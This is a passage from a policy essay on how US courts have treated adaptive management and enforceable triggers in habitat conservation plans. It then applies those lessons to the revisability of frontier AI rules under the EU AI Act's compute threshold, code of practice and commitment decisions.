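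Such general language gives the Services very little to enforce. Suppose a 50-year plan from 2005 commits the holder to "consider climate change through adaptive management" but specifies no threshold or response. In 2030 the streams become too warm for a protected fish, which now needs shade trees on land that the plan left open to logging. The holder can refuse to do more, arguing that warming was foreseeable in 2005 and that the plan contains no measure for it. The Services would have to reply that the change was unforeseeable, which is hard to argue about global warming. If warming did bring conditions that nobody could have foreseen, Camacho and colleagues expected more of the burden to fall on the federal government, which already had trouble paying for surprises.

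A temperature trigger and an agreed maximum width for the strip of trees, as in the earlier stream example, would have been enough for a better plan, even without an accurate forecast. But the parties would have had to agree on how to share the risk while they were still uncertain about its size. Both sides can avoid that uncomfortable negotiation by settling for a vague sentence about adaptive management.

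The Services' 2024 regulations deal with this gap only in new plans. Older permits keep their original terms, and a 50-year permit issued in 1999 runs until 2049. Managers of older plans can still study the problem voluntarily. The 2025 annual report of the Coachella Valley Multiple Species Habitat Conservation Plan has an appendix on the area's vulnerability to climate change. But this is easier for a public body that runs a regional plan than for a company that would have to give up timber as a result.

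### Did species do better?

*Endangered species conservation on private land* (Langpap and Kerkvliet, 2012) provides the most favourable evidence. It combined the recovery status that the Fish and Wildlife Service had reported to Congress for each listed species with data on the species' characteristics and on habitat plans. Plans had a significant positive effect on recovery status, and the benefit appeared to be greater for species with relatively larger plans. There was no strong evidence that plans covering more species worked better. Weiland notes in *Resource economists find conservation plans contribute to species recovery* that the two economists urged the agencies to encourage more plans and make permits easier to get.

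Species with and without plans are hard to compare because plans are not assigned at random. The permit criteria make it easier to approve plans for species that can tolerate some loss, and those species might have done better anyway. But landowners apply where they want to build or log, so plans may be concentrated on species under unusual pressure, which would make the plans look worse than they are. A statistical model can adjust for measured differences, such as the type of animal or the size of its range, but it is harder to adjust for local politics or for an energetic regional office that both negotiates plans and helps the species in other ways. Another difficulty is that the official status ratings come from an agency that also approves the plans.

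Researchers have faced the same problem in judging the Endangered Species Act as a whole. *The Effectiveness of Listing under the U.S. Endangered Species Act* compared listed species with similar unlisted ones between 1993 and 2004. A fair comparison required considerable work, including accounting for the politics of listing by using the environmental voting records of politicians who represented each species' habitat. The paper found no significant overall effect of listing. This does not contradict Langpap and Kerkvliet, who studied plans rather than listing.

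Brunk and colleagues instead followed one plan closely. They studied the marbled murrelet, a seabird that nests in old forest, on land in northern California that the Pacific Lumber Company owned when its plan began in 1999. The plan prohibited most logging in six stands of old-growth forest. Over 17 years, surveyors watched and listened for the birds in four of these stands and in two protected public forests nearby. They also used radar to count the birds as they flew inland.

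Murrelets used about 85% of the survey sites in the public forests and 46% of those in the company's stands, but the public forests had been better habitat from the start. Brunk and colleagues therefore compared trends, and found no clear difference. Radar counts fell by 12 to 17% a year on both kinds of land. At that rate, 5 to 13% of the original count would remain after the sixteen years between the first and last radar surveys. The likely cause was warm water at sea, which reduces the birds' food and discourages them from breeding. The researchers concluded that the plan had probably not made the regional decline worse.

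Without the public forests for comparison, the same numbers would have looked as if the plan had failed badly. The study has limits. It covered only the protected stands, not the surrounding land where the company could still log. Murrelets are long-lived and tend to return to the same nesting places, so they may be slow to abandon damaged forest. One of the four researchers worked for the company that now owns the land. But the plan paid for the monitoring that made the study possible, which few other plans have done.

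In the broadest study, Harl and colleagues reached no conclusion about whether the plans protected species. They checked a sample of 629 plans for required documents, adequate monitoring and consistent conservation measures. So many documents were missing that they had difficulty measuring the programme's overall effect, or even the quality of its monitoring. The conservation measures they could examine were often inconsistent. Harl and colleagues work for Defenders of Wildlife, which campaigns for stronger protection but also describes habitat plans as potentially one of the most valuable tools for reconciling conservation with development.

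These findings are compatible with those of Langpap and Kerkvliet, because a plan can protect a forest even if its annual reports are missing, and species can improve without anyone knowing which measure helped them. But an agency would need the missing records to decide what to put in the next plan, since the average effect in the 2012 study is of little help with that.

### Compared with what?

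Supporters of habitat plans reply that the realistic alternative was often unplanned destruction, not the ideal plan that critics use for comparison. Brunk and colleagues cite several studies that support this, showing that the Endangered Species Act can lead landowners to clear habitat before a protected animal arrives. They also note that species are most vulnerable to habitat loss on private land. The government rarely prosecuted anyone for destroying habitat, so a strict ban might have achieved less than a negotiated plan. In the murrelet case, the plan was part of a settlement that ended a decade of conflict and transferred 3,024 hectares of old forest to the federal government.

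The strength of this argument depends on how much habitat a plan allows the owner to clear. Suppose a landowner has 1,000 acres of habitat, and a plan would protect 600 and allow the owner to clear 400. Without the plan, the owner clears everything with probability q and otherwise clears nothing. The expected area left without the plan is 1,000 × (1 − q) acres, so the plan saves more habitat only if q is greater than 40%. A q that high is plausible where enforcement is weak and the land is valuable.

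The threshold is higher for the Balcones Canyonlands plan, which allowed the loss of 74% of the golden-cheeked warbler's habitat in the area. By the same calculation, the plan was better than no plan only if more than 74% would otherwise have disappeared. The calculation treats every acre as equal, which may undervalue the plan, because one well-managed reserve may support more birds than the same area in scattered fragments. But it also assumes that the plan produces the promised reserve, and for many plans nobody has kept the records needed to check.

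## What have courts demanded of agencies that promise to adapt later?

An agency that approves a plan without knowing whether it will work can defend the decision by promising to monitor the results and adjust. American courts have ruled on this defense in dozens of cases about forests, rivers, pastures, gas fields and habitat plans. Judges mostly support adaptive management in principle, but they have been less willing to accept it in place of evidence the law required before approval.

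### Two surveys of the cases

Ruhl and Fischman searched two legal databases in May 2010 and found 120 federal decisions that used the phrase "adaptive management", most of them only in passing. In 31 decisions, the court considered whether the agency's use of adaptive management was legal, and the government lost more than half of those. That is a poor record given that judges normally defer to agencies, although agencies often lose in this field. The Forest Service, for example, won only 57.6% of 729 challenges to its management decisions between 1989 and 2002.

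Fischman and Ruhl repeated the exercise in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies* (2016), which covers opinions up to January 2015. They found 216 opinions, of which 102 involved a challenge to adaptive management and 53 applied the law to the adaptive element itself. Courts overturned the agency in 45% of the 53, or about 24. The 53 presumably include most of the earlier 31, so the drop from "more than half" to 45% does not show how much agencies improved.

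Neither figure measures how often adaptive plans are unlawful. Opponents choose which plans to fight, and they have little reason to sue over a sound plan or one with low stakes. If agencies had adopted a hypothetical 1,000 adaptive plans and courts had overturned 24, the failure rate would be 2.4%. Lawsuits that settle usually leave no opinion to count. Some of the government's losses had nothing to do with adaptive management. A win shows only that the plan broke no law, and Ruhl and Fischman accept that courts may approve "terrible applications" of the method. Judges usually see a plan soon after its approval, before anyone knows whether the agency will keep its promises.

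The opinions are more useful as evidence of what judges look for. The 2016 survey found three recurring defects: plans lacked clear objectives or monitoring, set no thresholds, or did not say what the agency would do once the data crossed a threshold. The two scholars call plans with these gaps AM-lite. They blame much of the problem on small budgets, which give field managers a reason to get the work done now and postpone the learning. At its worst, AM-lite lets an agency put off a decision it would rather not make.

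### Objectives and monitoring

In 2006 a federal court in Idaho considered a challenge by Western Watersheds Project, a conservation group, to the Forest Service's grazing decisions for the Sawtooth National Forest. The agency relied on an adaptive strategy but had not defined the protocols it would use or described the monitoring the strategy depended on.

The Forest Service did better in California's Sierra Nevada, where its plans posed a short-term risk to the California spotted owl. *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning* (Schultz and Nie, 2012) describes how the agency treated that risk as something to test. It committed to monitoring the effects and supported its expectations with reliable modelling. In 2008 a court accepted this approach under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental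 effects of major actions before taking them. The agency was uncertain in both forests, but in the Sierra Nevada the court could see what the agency expected to happen and how it would find out if it was wrong.

Western Watersheds Project won a larger grazing case, *Western Watersheds Project v. Salazar* (2012), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho. It had challenged about 600 decisions by the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages much of the federal land in the West. The parties chose five grazing permit renewals as test cases. All five areas contained degraded habitat of the sage grouse, a declining ground-nesting bird.

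On one of them, the Rockville allotment, the BLM planned to measure the height of grass stubble, damage to stream banks and how much of the forage the livestock ate. It first told ranchers that they had to follow these standards precisely. Then it removed the standards from the permits' mandatory terms and explained that it did not intend to act immediately against a rancher who missed them.

The BLM also claimed to be reducing grazing at Rockville. It lowered the limit from 2,423 to 2,288 animal unit months (one is roughly the forage a cow eats in a month). But ranchers had used an average of 1,914, so the new limit allowed about 20% more grazing than the level that had helped degrade the land. The court found that the five renewals violated the BLM's land use plans, its rangeland regulations and NEPA. Better monitoring would not have fixed this, because the BLM had measured its improvement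 against the old limit instead of actual use.

### Thresholds and responses

In 2007 the Fish and Wildlife Service removed the grizzly bears around Yellowstone from the list of threatened species. The bears eat the seeds of the whitebark pine, which beetles and disease were killing. The agency said it would monitor the pine's decline and adapt. A federal judge in Montana set the delisting aside in 2009, holding that a commitment to future monitoring could not replace the findings the statute required. Two years later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed part of that ruling but agreed that the agency had not dealt with the loss of the pine. The agency had set no level of pine loss that would require action, and the court refused to treat "adaptive management" as an answer to scientific uncertainty.

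A threshold is not enough if crossing it leads only to a discussion. The clearest examples come from California's Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta, where two of the world's largest water projects divert water that fish need. The projects' operators had to consult the Services, which write a "biological opinion" on whether a federal action will jeopardize a protected species. The Fish and Wildlife Service wrote one for the delta smelt, a small threatened fish, and the National Marine Fisheries Service wrote another for salmon and their relatives. Both agencies relied on adaptive management, and Judge Oliver Wanger of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California reviewed both opinions.

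Wanger rejected the smelt plan in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007) even though it was detailed. Its "risk assessment matrix" set criteria that, once met, required a working group to convene and consider a range of changes to the projects' operations. But nothing guaranteed that the meeting would lead to any action to protect the smelt. The plan therefore did not make it reasonably certain, as the law required, that the projects would not jeopardise the species.

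In *Pacific Coast Federation of Fishermen's Associations v. Gutierrez* (2008), Wanger accepted the salmon protocol. It required the operators to reopen consultation if the temperature exceeded 56°F, and the biological opinion imposed definite, enforceable requirements on them. Wanger still sent the opinion back to the agency because of other defects.

Wanger had also contrasted the smelt plan with a habitat conservation plan for the Natomas Basin, near Sacramento. Ruhl and Fischman think the Natomas plan was the vaguer of the two. But it had quantified objectives and required specific kinds of mitigation, such as buying conservation land, changing the size of reserves and modifying farming practices. The managers could adjust these measures but could not decide to do nothing. Another judge had overturned the permit in 2000, partly because the plan covered a much wider area than the parties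 committed to it could control, but here too the adaptive part survived.

Courts have raised the same objection against private companies. In 2009 a federal court in Maryland stopped construction of a wind farm that was likely to kill endangered Indiana bats. The company's state permit required it to consult a technical committee about the "potential for adaptive management". The court ruled that the company still needed an incidental take permit because this arrangement was too discretionary.

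After losing the smelt case, the Fish and Wildlife Service wrote a far more specific opinion. One measure required operators in wet years to send enough water through the delta in September and October to keep the edge of the salt water within 74 kilometres of the Golden Gate Bridge. Water suppliers sued, and Wanger ruled for them on several points, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the opinion in 2014. Defining a response reassures the public, but it also gives the people it burdens specific requirements to challenge.

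### Measures that nobody has chosen yet

Courts have been especially sceptical when an agency counts the benefits of measures it has not yet identified. On the Columbia River, where federal dams harm salmon, the National Marine Fisheries Service issued a ten-year opinion in 2008. It soon added triggers, under which a significant decline in the fish would set off "rapid response actions" involving the dams, predators, fishing and hatcheries. Opponents argued that the triggers left too little margin for safety and led to weak measures.

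Judge James Redden rejected the opinion in 2011 on a simpler ground. The agency had identified specific habitat projects only up to 2013 but relied on improvements from unspecified projects for the following five years. Redden accepted that an agency may choose its actions and later modify them through adaptive management, but not that it may merely promise to choose them later. Another judge rejected the next version in 2016. The parties agreed to pause the litigation in 2023, and it resumed in 2025 after the federal government withdrew from the agreement.

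A permit with No Surprises assurances makes such gaps harder to repair. *Southwest Center for Biological Diversity v. Bartel* (2006) concerned San Diego's 50-year permit, which covered several species that live in vernal pools (shallow pools that fill in the rainy season). The plan relied partly on federal wetland protection, but a 2001 Supreme Court decision had removed that protection from many isolated pools. The court blocked the permit's use for these species. It also held that a long-term permit needs some procedure for unforeseen circumstances, which Ruhl and Fischman consider close to requiring adaptive management. A challenge to the No Surprises rule itself failed in 2007, but under *Bartel* the assurances do not protect a permit whose underlying plan is inadequate.

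### Why a vaguer plan survived

*Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2010) seems at first to contradict these cases. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the BLM's plan for natural gas development on more than 270,000 acres in Wyoming's Atlantic Rim. The BLM had left the exact measures for protecting land and wildlife to later decisions about particular sites, and said it would adapt as it learned more.

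One reason was that the statutes differ. NEPA requires an agency to study and disclose environmental harm, but not to avoid it. A full environmental impact statement must discuss ways to reduce the harm, but the agency doesn't have to guarantee that they will work. The Endangered Species Act, by contrast, requires the agency to ensure that its action will not jeopardize protected species.

The other reason was timing, because the Atlantic Rim plan did not itself authorise anyone to disturb a particular piece of ground. The BLM still had to evaluate specific activities in later studies that would build on the first one, an arrangement called tiering. Opponents would therefore have another chance to object, with more detailed information.

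In *High Sierra Hikers Association v. Weingardt* (2007), another NEPA case, the Forest Service had relaxed a ban on campfires in high parts of a wilderness, although problems such as seeds and diseases arriving in firewood brought in from elsewhere appeared in its own record. The agency said it could monitor and adjust. The court held that adaptive management did not excuse the agency from addressing these problems first, because campers could light fires as soon as the decision took effect.

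Courts also want more assurance when an agency skips the full impact statement because it expects mitigation to keep the effects small. According to Schultz and Nie, judges in these cases generally look for moderately high assurance, but not certainty, that the agency will carry out the mitigation.

Tiering can help a weak plan survive in court, but it doesn't make the plan effective. In 2007, managers at the National Elk Refuge in Wyoming planned to reduce the winter elk population from 13,000 to 11,000 and move away from feeding the animals, which crowds them together and spreads disease. They promised a "structured framework" of criteria for the transition but did not describe it. The courts upheld the plan, but the refuge did not adopt a detailed plan for reducing the feeding until 2019.

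### One final decision or many small ones?

The cases reflect a deeper conflict between adaptive management and American administrative law, which requires most procedure before a single final decision. An agency that has taken comments, built a record and survived a lawsuit has little reason to reopen the question. In *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management*, Craig and Ruhl (2014) compare the conventional decision to a switch and adaptive management to a dial that the agency keeps turning.

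If every adjustment an agency made counted as a final decision, opponents could challenge each one in court, but if none did, they might never get a hearing. An agency cannot settle whether a decision is final by calling it provisional. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court let two landowners challenge an order to restore a wetland even though the agency had invited them to discuss it informally.

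Judges also expect an agency to be fairly confident that its decision will meet the statute's goal. In 2000 an appeals court threw out a fishing quota that had only an 18% chance of meeting its conservation target. The ruling was sensible for a quota that the agency presented as adequate. But an agency running an experiment may start with a measure that will probably need changing, and saying so gives its opponents evidence to use in court.

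Some large plans have partly avoided the problem. The Northwest Forest Plan, which covers 24.4 million acres in Washington, Oregon and northern California, expressly anticipated new information. In 1999 a court therefore refused to require another impact statement when such information appeared, but it stopped timber sales because the agencies had not done the wildlife surveys the plan required. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit stopped other sales after the government weakened the survey requirements for the red tree vole, a small forest rodent. The government called this an adaptive adjustment, but the court held that it went beyond what the original study had considered. Agencies could adjust within the plan's framework, but they needed a new procedure to change one of its basic standards.

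Large plans have generally done better in court than small ones. They leave more room for trade-offs between places and uses, and for areas where managers can compare treatments. About half of the litigation in the 2010 survey came from four large programmes, including the Northwest Forest Plan and the delta.

### A separate procedure for adaptive plans

Craig and Ruhl propose a law that would create a separate track for adaptive management. They would keep public comment and court review but concentrate them at fixed points in a repeating cycle:

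1. Unless the legislature has already decided the matter, the agency uses notice and comment to show that the problem suits adaptive management. Opponents have 90 days to sue.
2. The agency adopts a plan, again through notice and comment. The plan must state its goals, likely threats, indicators and monitoring methods, and explain how the agency will tell whether its own measures caused a change. Opponents have 30 days to sue.
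3. The agency carries out the plan, normally for no more than five years. It can adjust its measures without new comments or ordinary court review, but must publish monitoring data every six months and report on its adjustments every year.
4. At the end of the period, the agency explains what it has learned and adopts a new plan through notice and comment, which opponents can again challenge.

A court would ask whether the plan was a reasonable way to make progress, including in reducing uncertainty, without requiring confidence that the first round would achieve the final goal.

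The plan must also contain "abort indicators", results so bad that the agency should stop. If these results occurred, the agency could end the plan with 30 days' notice, or members of the public could ask a court to end it. Members of the public could also sue if the agency abandoned its plan, failed to publish its data, or kept going after an unexpected disaster had undermined the plan's assumptions.

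The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is a precedent for such special treatment. It adjusts interest rates without notice and comment, and courts have long declined to review those decisions because conditions change faster than a lawsuit can proceed. But its decisions act on the whole economy through financial markets, while an adaptive regulator might change what one company has to do.

Craig and Ruhl expect the extra discretion to make many people uncomfortable. They answer that the public could comment repeatedly, instead of only once as with a conventional rule. This is a fair reply for organisations that can follow a programme for decades. It helps less if an adjustment in year two harms a fishing community that nobody had thought of when the plan was open for comment. That community might have to wait until year five. To stop the plan earlier, it would need "clear and convincing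 evidence", a demanding standard, and it would generally have to pay its own legal costs even if it won.

The exemptions are more troubling. A plan on the adaptive track would not need an environmental impact statement, a cost-benefit analysis or consultation about whether it would jeopardise protected species, unless the statute behind the programme required them. Craig and Ruhl offer these exemptions to reward agencies for accepting the strict planning requirements. But the smelt plan failed in court because the biological opinion from the consultation did not ensure any action to protect the fish. Without consultation, opponents would have no such opinion to challenge, so exempting plans from it would remove one of the most effective checks on AM-lite.

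Under Craig and Ruhl's proposal, which Congress has not enacted, regulated companies would know when the next full review was due and which indicators mattered. They might not know how much an adjustment before then could cost them, because a plan would not have to include a cost ceiling. Craig and Ruhl acknowledge that concerns about fairness are greater when adjustments change private parties' obligations. They also think adaptive management is unsuitable for most agency decisions.

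### Making a trigger enforceable

Under existing law, an agency can show that it will act by committing itself to triggers. Schultz and Nie studied how federal and state agencies use them in managing land and wildlife:

| Plan | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Pinedale gas field, Wyoming | Mule deer decline by 15% | The BLM chooses from listed measures, such as buying out leases or improving habitat |
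| Phased gas development | Used land is functioning habitat again | The agency considers opening the next area |
| Montana wolf plan | More than 20 breeding pairs | The state allows an annual hunt |
| Elk in Rocky Mountain National Park | Vegetation has not improved after five years | More fencing, fertility control and possibly wolves |

Two of these triggers loosen restrictions when conditions improve. Schultz and Nie would call most such arrangements contingency planning, because the manager can carry out the response without learning why the deer declined. They still see triggers as a way to limit an agency's discretion and give both sides some certainty.

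The wording of an agency's promise to adapt later largely determines whether anyone can enforce it. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Bureau of Land Management had written in a land use plan that off-road vehicle use "will be monitored and closed if warranted". The Supreme Court held that this was not a binding, enforceable commitment. Judges are also reluctant to assess the quality of monitoring as long as the agency does some.

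Courts are more willing to intervene when monitoring is a precondition for something the agency wants to do. The surveys in the Northwest Forest Plan had force because the agencies had to complete them before cutting trees. A rule that an agency may not approve new wells until it has published this year's deer count is therefore much stronger than a promise to count the deer every year. Schultz and Nie recommend that a plan also specify what to measure and when, the level that triggers action, the action itself and a deadline for it. A legally binding document, such as an incidental take permit, is the safest place for these terms.

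Monitoring also has to be funded, and it is often the first thing agencies cut. For the Northwest Forest Plan, it cost more than $50 million over ten years. In the 1997 sample of habitat plans, 98% named a source of money for mitigation, but only 77% had significant funds set aside at the start. If the regulated industry pays for monitoring, it should not also control the results. At Pinedale, gas companies helped develop the monitoring plans and write the contracts, so critics accused them of trying to influence the science. Schultz and Nie suggest an oversight board that includes several parties.

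### Where should the trigger be?

A trigger set at the point of serious damage comes too late, because measuring a decline and responding to it both take time. Suppose a population is falling by 10% a year and must not drop below 500 animals (all figures are invented). If biologists need two years to confirm the decline and the response takes another three to work, the population will shrink to 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of its size at the trigger before the decline stops. The trigger has to be at about 850 animals, since 500 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 847. A danger threshold for AI models would need a similar allowance for delay.

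But an early trigger, such as one at 850, will sometimes require expensive action when nothing is wrong, because many populations rise and fall naturally. This might have happened with the Coachella Valley lizards during the drought. Schultz and Nie recommend graded levels instead of a single limit. A yellow level might require more monitoring or slower development, while a red level would be a limit that nobody may exceed.

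Scientists can estimate these risks, but their estimates don't determine how much risk is acceptable. Federal and state wolf plans in the northern Rockies used a recovery threshold of 30 breeding pairs and 300 wolves, while opponents argued for 2,000 to 5,000. Legal standards can sometimes narrow such disputes, especially where a law already sets a number, as air quality rules do.

The choice of baseline can change a trigger's effect without changing its wording. At Pinedale, the BLM's trigger was a 15% decline in deer measured from 2006, six years after gas development had intensified. Suppose there had been 1,000 deer in 2000 and 700 in 2006. The trigger would have been reached at 595 deer, instead of 850 with a 2000 baseline. Opponents also complained that the BLM counted the local deer as part of a larger herd, so heavy local losses would appear as a small percentage decline in the whole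 herd.

### How the law has changed since the surveys

Courts have continued to require definite commitments. When a federal project will harm a protected species, the Services generally have to state how much harm they allow, and exceeding that limit reopens consultation. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected the limits for the Atlantic Coast Pipeline because several were too vague to serve as triggers for reopening consultation. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit rejected the Fish and Wildlife Service's opinion on an Alaskan offshore oil project because it relied on uncertain measures to protect polar bears.

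The Services had tried to relax this requirement with a 2019 regulation, under which protective measures included in a proposed action need no additional demonstration of binding plans. But the Alaskan opinion predated the change.

Courts have also limited how cautious an agency may be. In 2023 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that the National Marine Fisheries Service had to estimate the likely effects of lobster fishing on endangered right whales rather than rely on worst-case assumptions. The ruling suggests that an agency wanting a wide safety margin needs support for it in the statute or the evidence, although the case was not about triggers.

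*Loper Bright* (2024) ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, which matters most for their authority to adapt. The Supreme Court said that a statute may still give an agency discretion, and that courts should then check the limits of that discretion and the agency's reasoning. Judges can also still defer to an agency's judgments about biology. But Craig and Ruhl would treat a statute's silence as permission to use their adaptive track, and an opponent could now ask a judge to decide independently whether an older statute allows a similar arrangement. A legislature that wants a regulator to keep adjusting its rules has more reason to authorize this expressly.

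*Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) made old rules easier to challenge. A truck stop that opened in 2018 wanted to challenge a 2011 regulation on debit card fees, although the usual time limit for suing a federal agency is six years. The Supreme Court held that the six years begin when the rule first injures the person suing. A newcomer can therefore challenge a rule that established companies have relied on for decades, unless a more specific statute sets a different limit. Congress can make the time limit run from the agency's action instead, and it would need to do so for the short deadlines in Craig and Ruhl's proposal to work.

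*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin, made NEPA challenges harder to win. The Supreme Court told judges to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of environmental studies, and said that a flaw in a study does not necessarily justify overturning the project. The hikers who defeated the campfire decision under NEPA might have more difficulty today. The ruling does not relax the Endangered Species Act's ban on jeopardy, so it gives less help to an agency with a plan like the one for the smelt. The 45% loss rate from 2016 probably overstates agencies' current risk when opponents rely on NEPA alone.

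Other changes to NEPA make it easier to build on an earlier study but may make agencies' promises harder to enforce. Since 2023, an agency has been able to rely on a broad study for five years without reviewing it again, unless substantial new circumstances or information arise. After that it must re-evaluate the analysis, a timetable close to the one Craig and Ruhl proposed. But in 2025 the White House withdrew the government-wide NEPA regulations, including one that required agencies to carry out the mitigation they had committed to in their decisions. Courts had already disagreed about whether citizens could enforce those commitments. Anyone who wants to be able to enforce a promise of later action now has even more reason to get it written into the permit.

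## How can today's frontier AI rules be tightened, and what can developers rely on?

The main frontier AI rules are general laws, so no frontier developer holds anything like an incidental take permit. A developer's certainty depends on how easily those laws can be changed and how each change affects companies that already complied. The European Union, California and New York differ widely on both points. Their laws are new, but the European Union has already revised its law, and New York revised its own before it took effect.

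### A threshold that the Commission can move

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

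The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, which changes non-essential parts of a law without a new legislative procedure. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, restates the steps. After the Commission notifies the European Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states' governments) of its measure, either can block it within three months or extend that period by three more. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law. Either can also withdraw the Commission's power, but changes already in force remain valid.

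A finished draft could therefore become law in about three to six months, but the Commission has been slow to produce one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, combined with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but it had put off work on the other criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models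 were about to cross the threshold. The July text still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

The right correction is not obvious, because a fixed threshold goes out of date in two opposite ways. As computing gets cheaper, more companies train models above 10²⁵ operations, so the rule covers more of them even though no one voted to tighten it. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing. Suppose a dangerous ability took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 and the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year (an invented rate). By 2026 it takes 10²⁵ ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10²³, so a model with that ability can fall far below the threshold. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would spare the weaker models that France and Germany had in mind, but the Commission would still have to find the efficient, dangerous model and designate it individually.

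In the terms Schultz and Nie use for wildlife plans, Article 51 gives the Commission a duty to act but sets no trigger. It lists algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons to amend the threshold, but doesn't specify what measured change in either would oblige the Commission to start.

A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model's actual capabilities do not present a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. If the Commission has designated a model individually, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. These procedures protect a company from a bad classification but not from a lowering of the threshold.

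### What a company gets for signing the code

The Act and the code of practice both require model evaluations that reflect the state of the art, so the duties can become stricter without any amendment. A developer with a weak test for biological weapons risk would struggle to comply with either text once a better test became standard. The code, published in July 2025, also requires a developer to reassess its safety framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if it has grounds to think the framework inadequate. The developer must record what it changed and why, and give the new version to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit, within five business days.

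The AI Office is supposed to encourage revisions of the code "as appropriate", and the Act sets no date for them. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, which would have given the code general validity throughout the EU. The Commission now assesses whether the code covers the Act's duties, publishes the assessment and keeps monitoring the results. According to the Omnibus, a formal act was unnecessary because the code has "limited legal effect". Removing this power makes the code easier to update, but it also rules out a kind of official approval that signatories might have relied on.

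Signatories to a code that the Commission considers adequate can still use it to show that they comply. They do not get a presumption of conformity, which would require the regulator to start by assuming that they comply. Only harmonised standards, technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request, give that presumption. *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Frontier developers therefore cannot obtain the strongest protection in the Act.

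This began to matter more on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers over these models took effect. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission must consider commitments under the code when it sets a fine, so signing may reduce a penalty. That is much weaker protection than the permit shield the Services considered for landowners, which would have treated compliance with the permit as compliance with the law.

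Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer that dislikes a revised version can refuse to sign and show by other means that it complies with the Act. Meta refused to sign the first version in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act. But a company that does not sign has to persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate, and it has even less basis for predicting whether the Commission will agree.

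### A binding deal that the regulator can reopen

The closest European counterpart to an individual habitat permit is a commitment decision, which the Omnibus introduced for AI products that the AI Office supervises. These include products a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If the AI Office is investigating such a product, the company can offer commitments. The AI Office can then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

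The regulator can reopen the case if the facts behind the decision change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if the company supplied incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. Landowners under No Surprises had much stronger protection, because those who complied kept their assurances even when the plan failed.

How far a company can rely on a commitments decision depends on what counts as a change in the facts. Suppose a company commits to a set of filters on its chatbot, and a year later outside researchers get around all of them in an afternoon. Only people's knowledge of the chatbot and its filters has changed. The AI Office could argue that the decision rested on a factual assumption, that the filters worked, which is no longer true. The company could answer that the filters were always this weak and that it had disclosed everything it knew. The regulation does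 not resolve this question, so a company negotiating commitments would benefit from resolving it in the text of the decision.

The original Act already contained a similar power for the models themselves. If the Commission has serious concerns about a model's systemic risk, the provider can offer measures to reduce it, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. That provision lists no grounds for reopening the matter, so both sides are less certain how long the assurance lasts.

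### Reviews on a fixed schedule

*Article 112* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited AI practices and of high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must also assess whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. By 2 August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the whole Act and propose amendments where appropriate.

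The schedule contains no separate review of the safety duties for frontier models. Those duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, so their first scheduled review could come four years later, as part of the general report. The Commission can propose changes sooner and must do so "if necessary", taking developments in technology into account, but it decides for itself what is necessary.

*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) is the most systematic assessment of these mechanisms. It compares eight EU digital laws from 2022 to 2024 on fourteen criteria, including whether regulators collect data on a law's effects, what prompts them to revise it, which parts they can change, and who is responsible for learning from experience. It finds the AI Act better equipped than most. The Act has several bodies that gather experience, including a board of member states that can recommend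 amendments, and it requires the AI Office to develop a method for judging risk levels. Only one other law in the sample, on semiconductors, defines comparable indicators.

Schrepel nevertheless concludes that these laws can detect problems better than they can respond to them. Only the Commission can initiate a change to the AI Act, so a national authority that sees harm in its own country can merely advise. Companies report in prose, which regulators cannot process automatically. Reviews every year or every four years are slow for a technology that can change within weeks.

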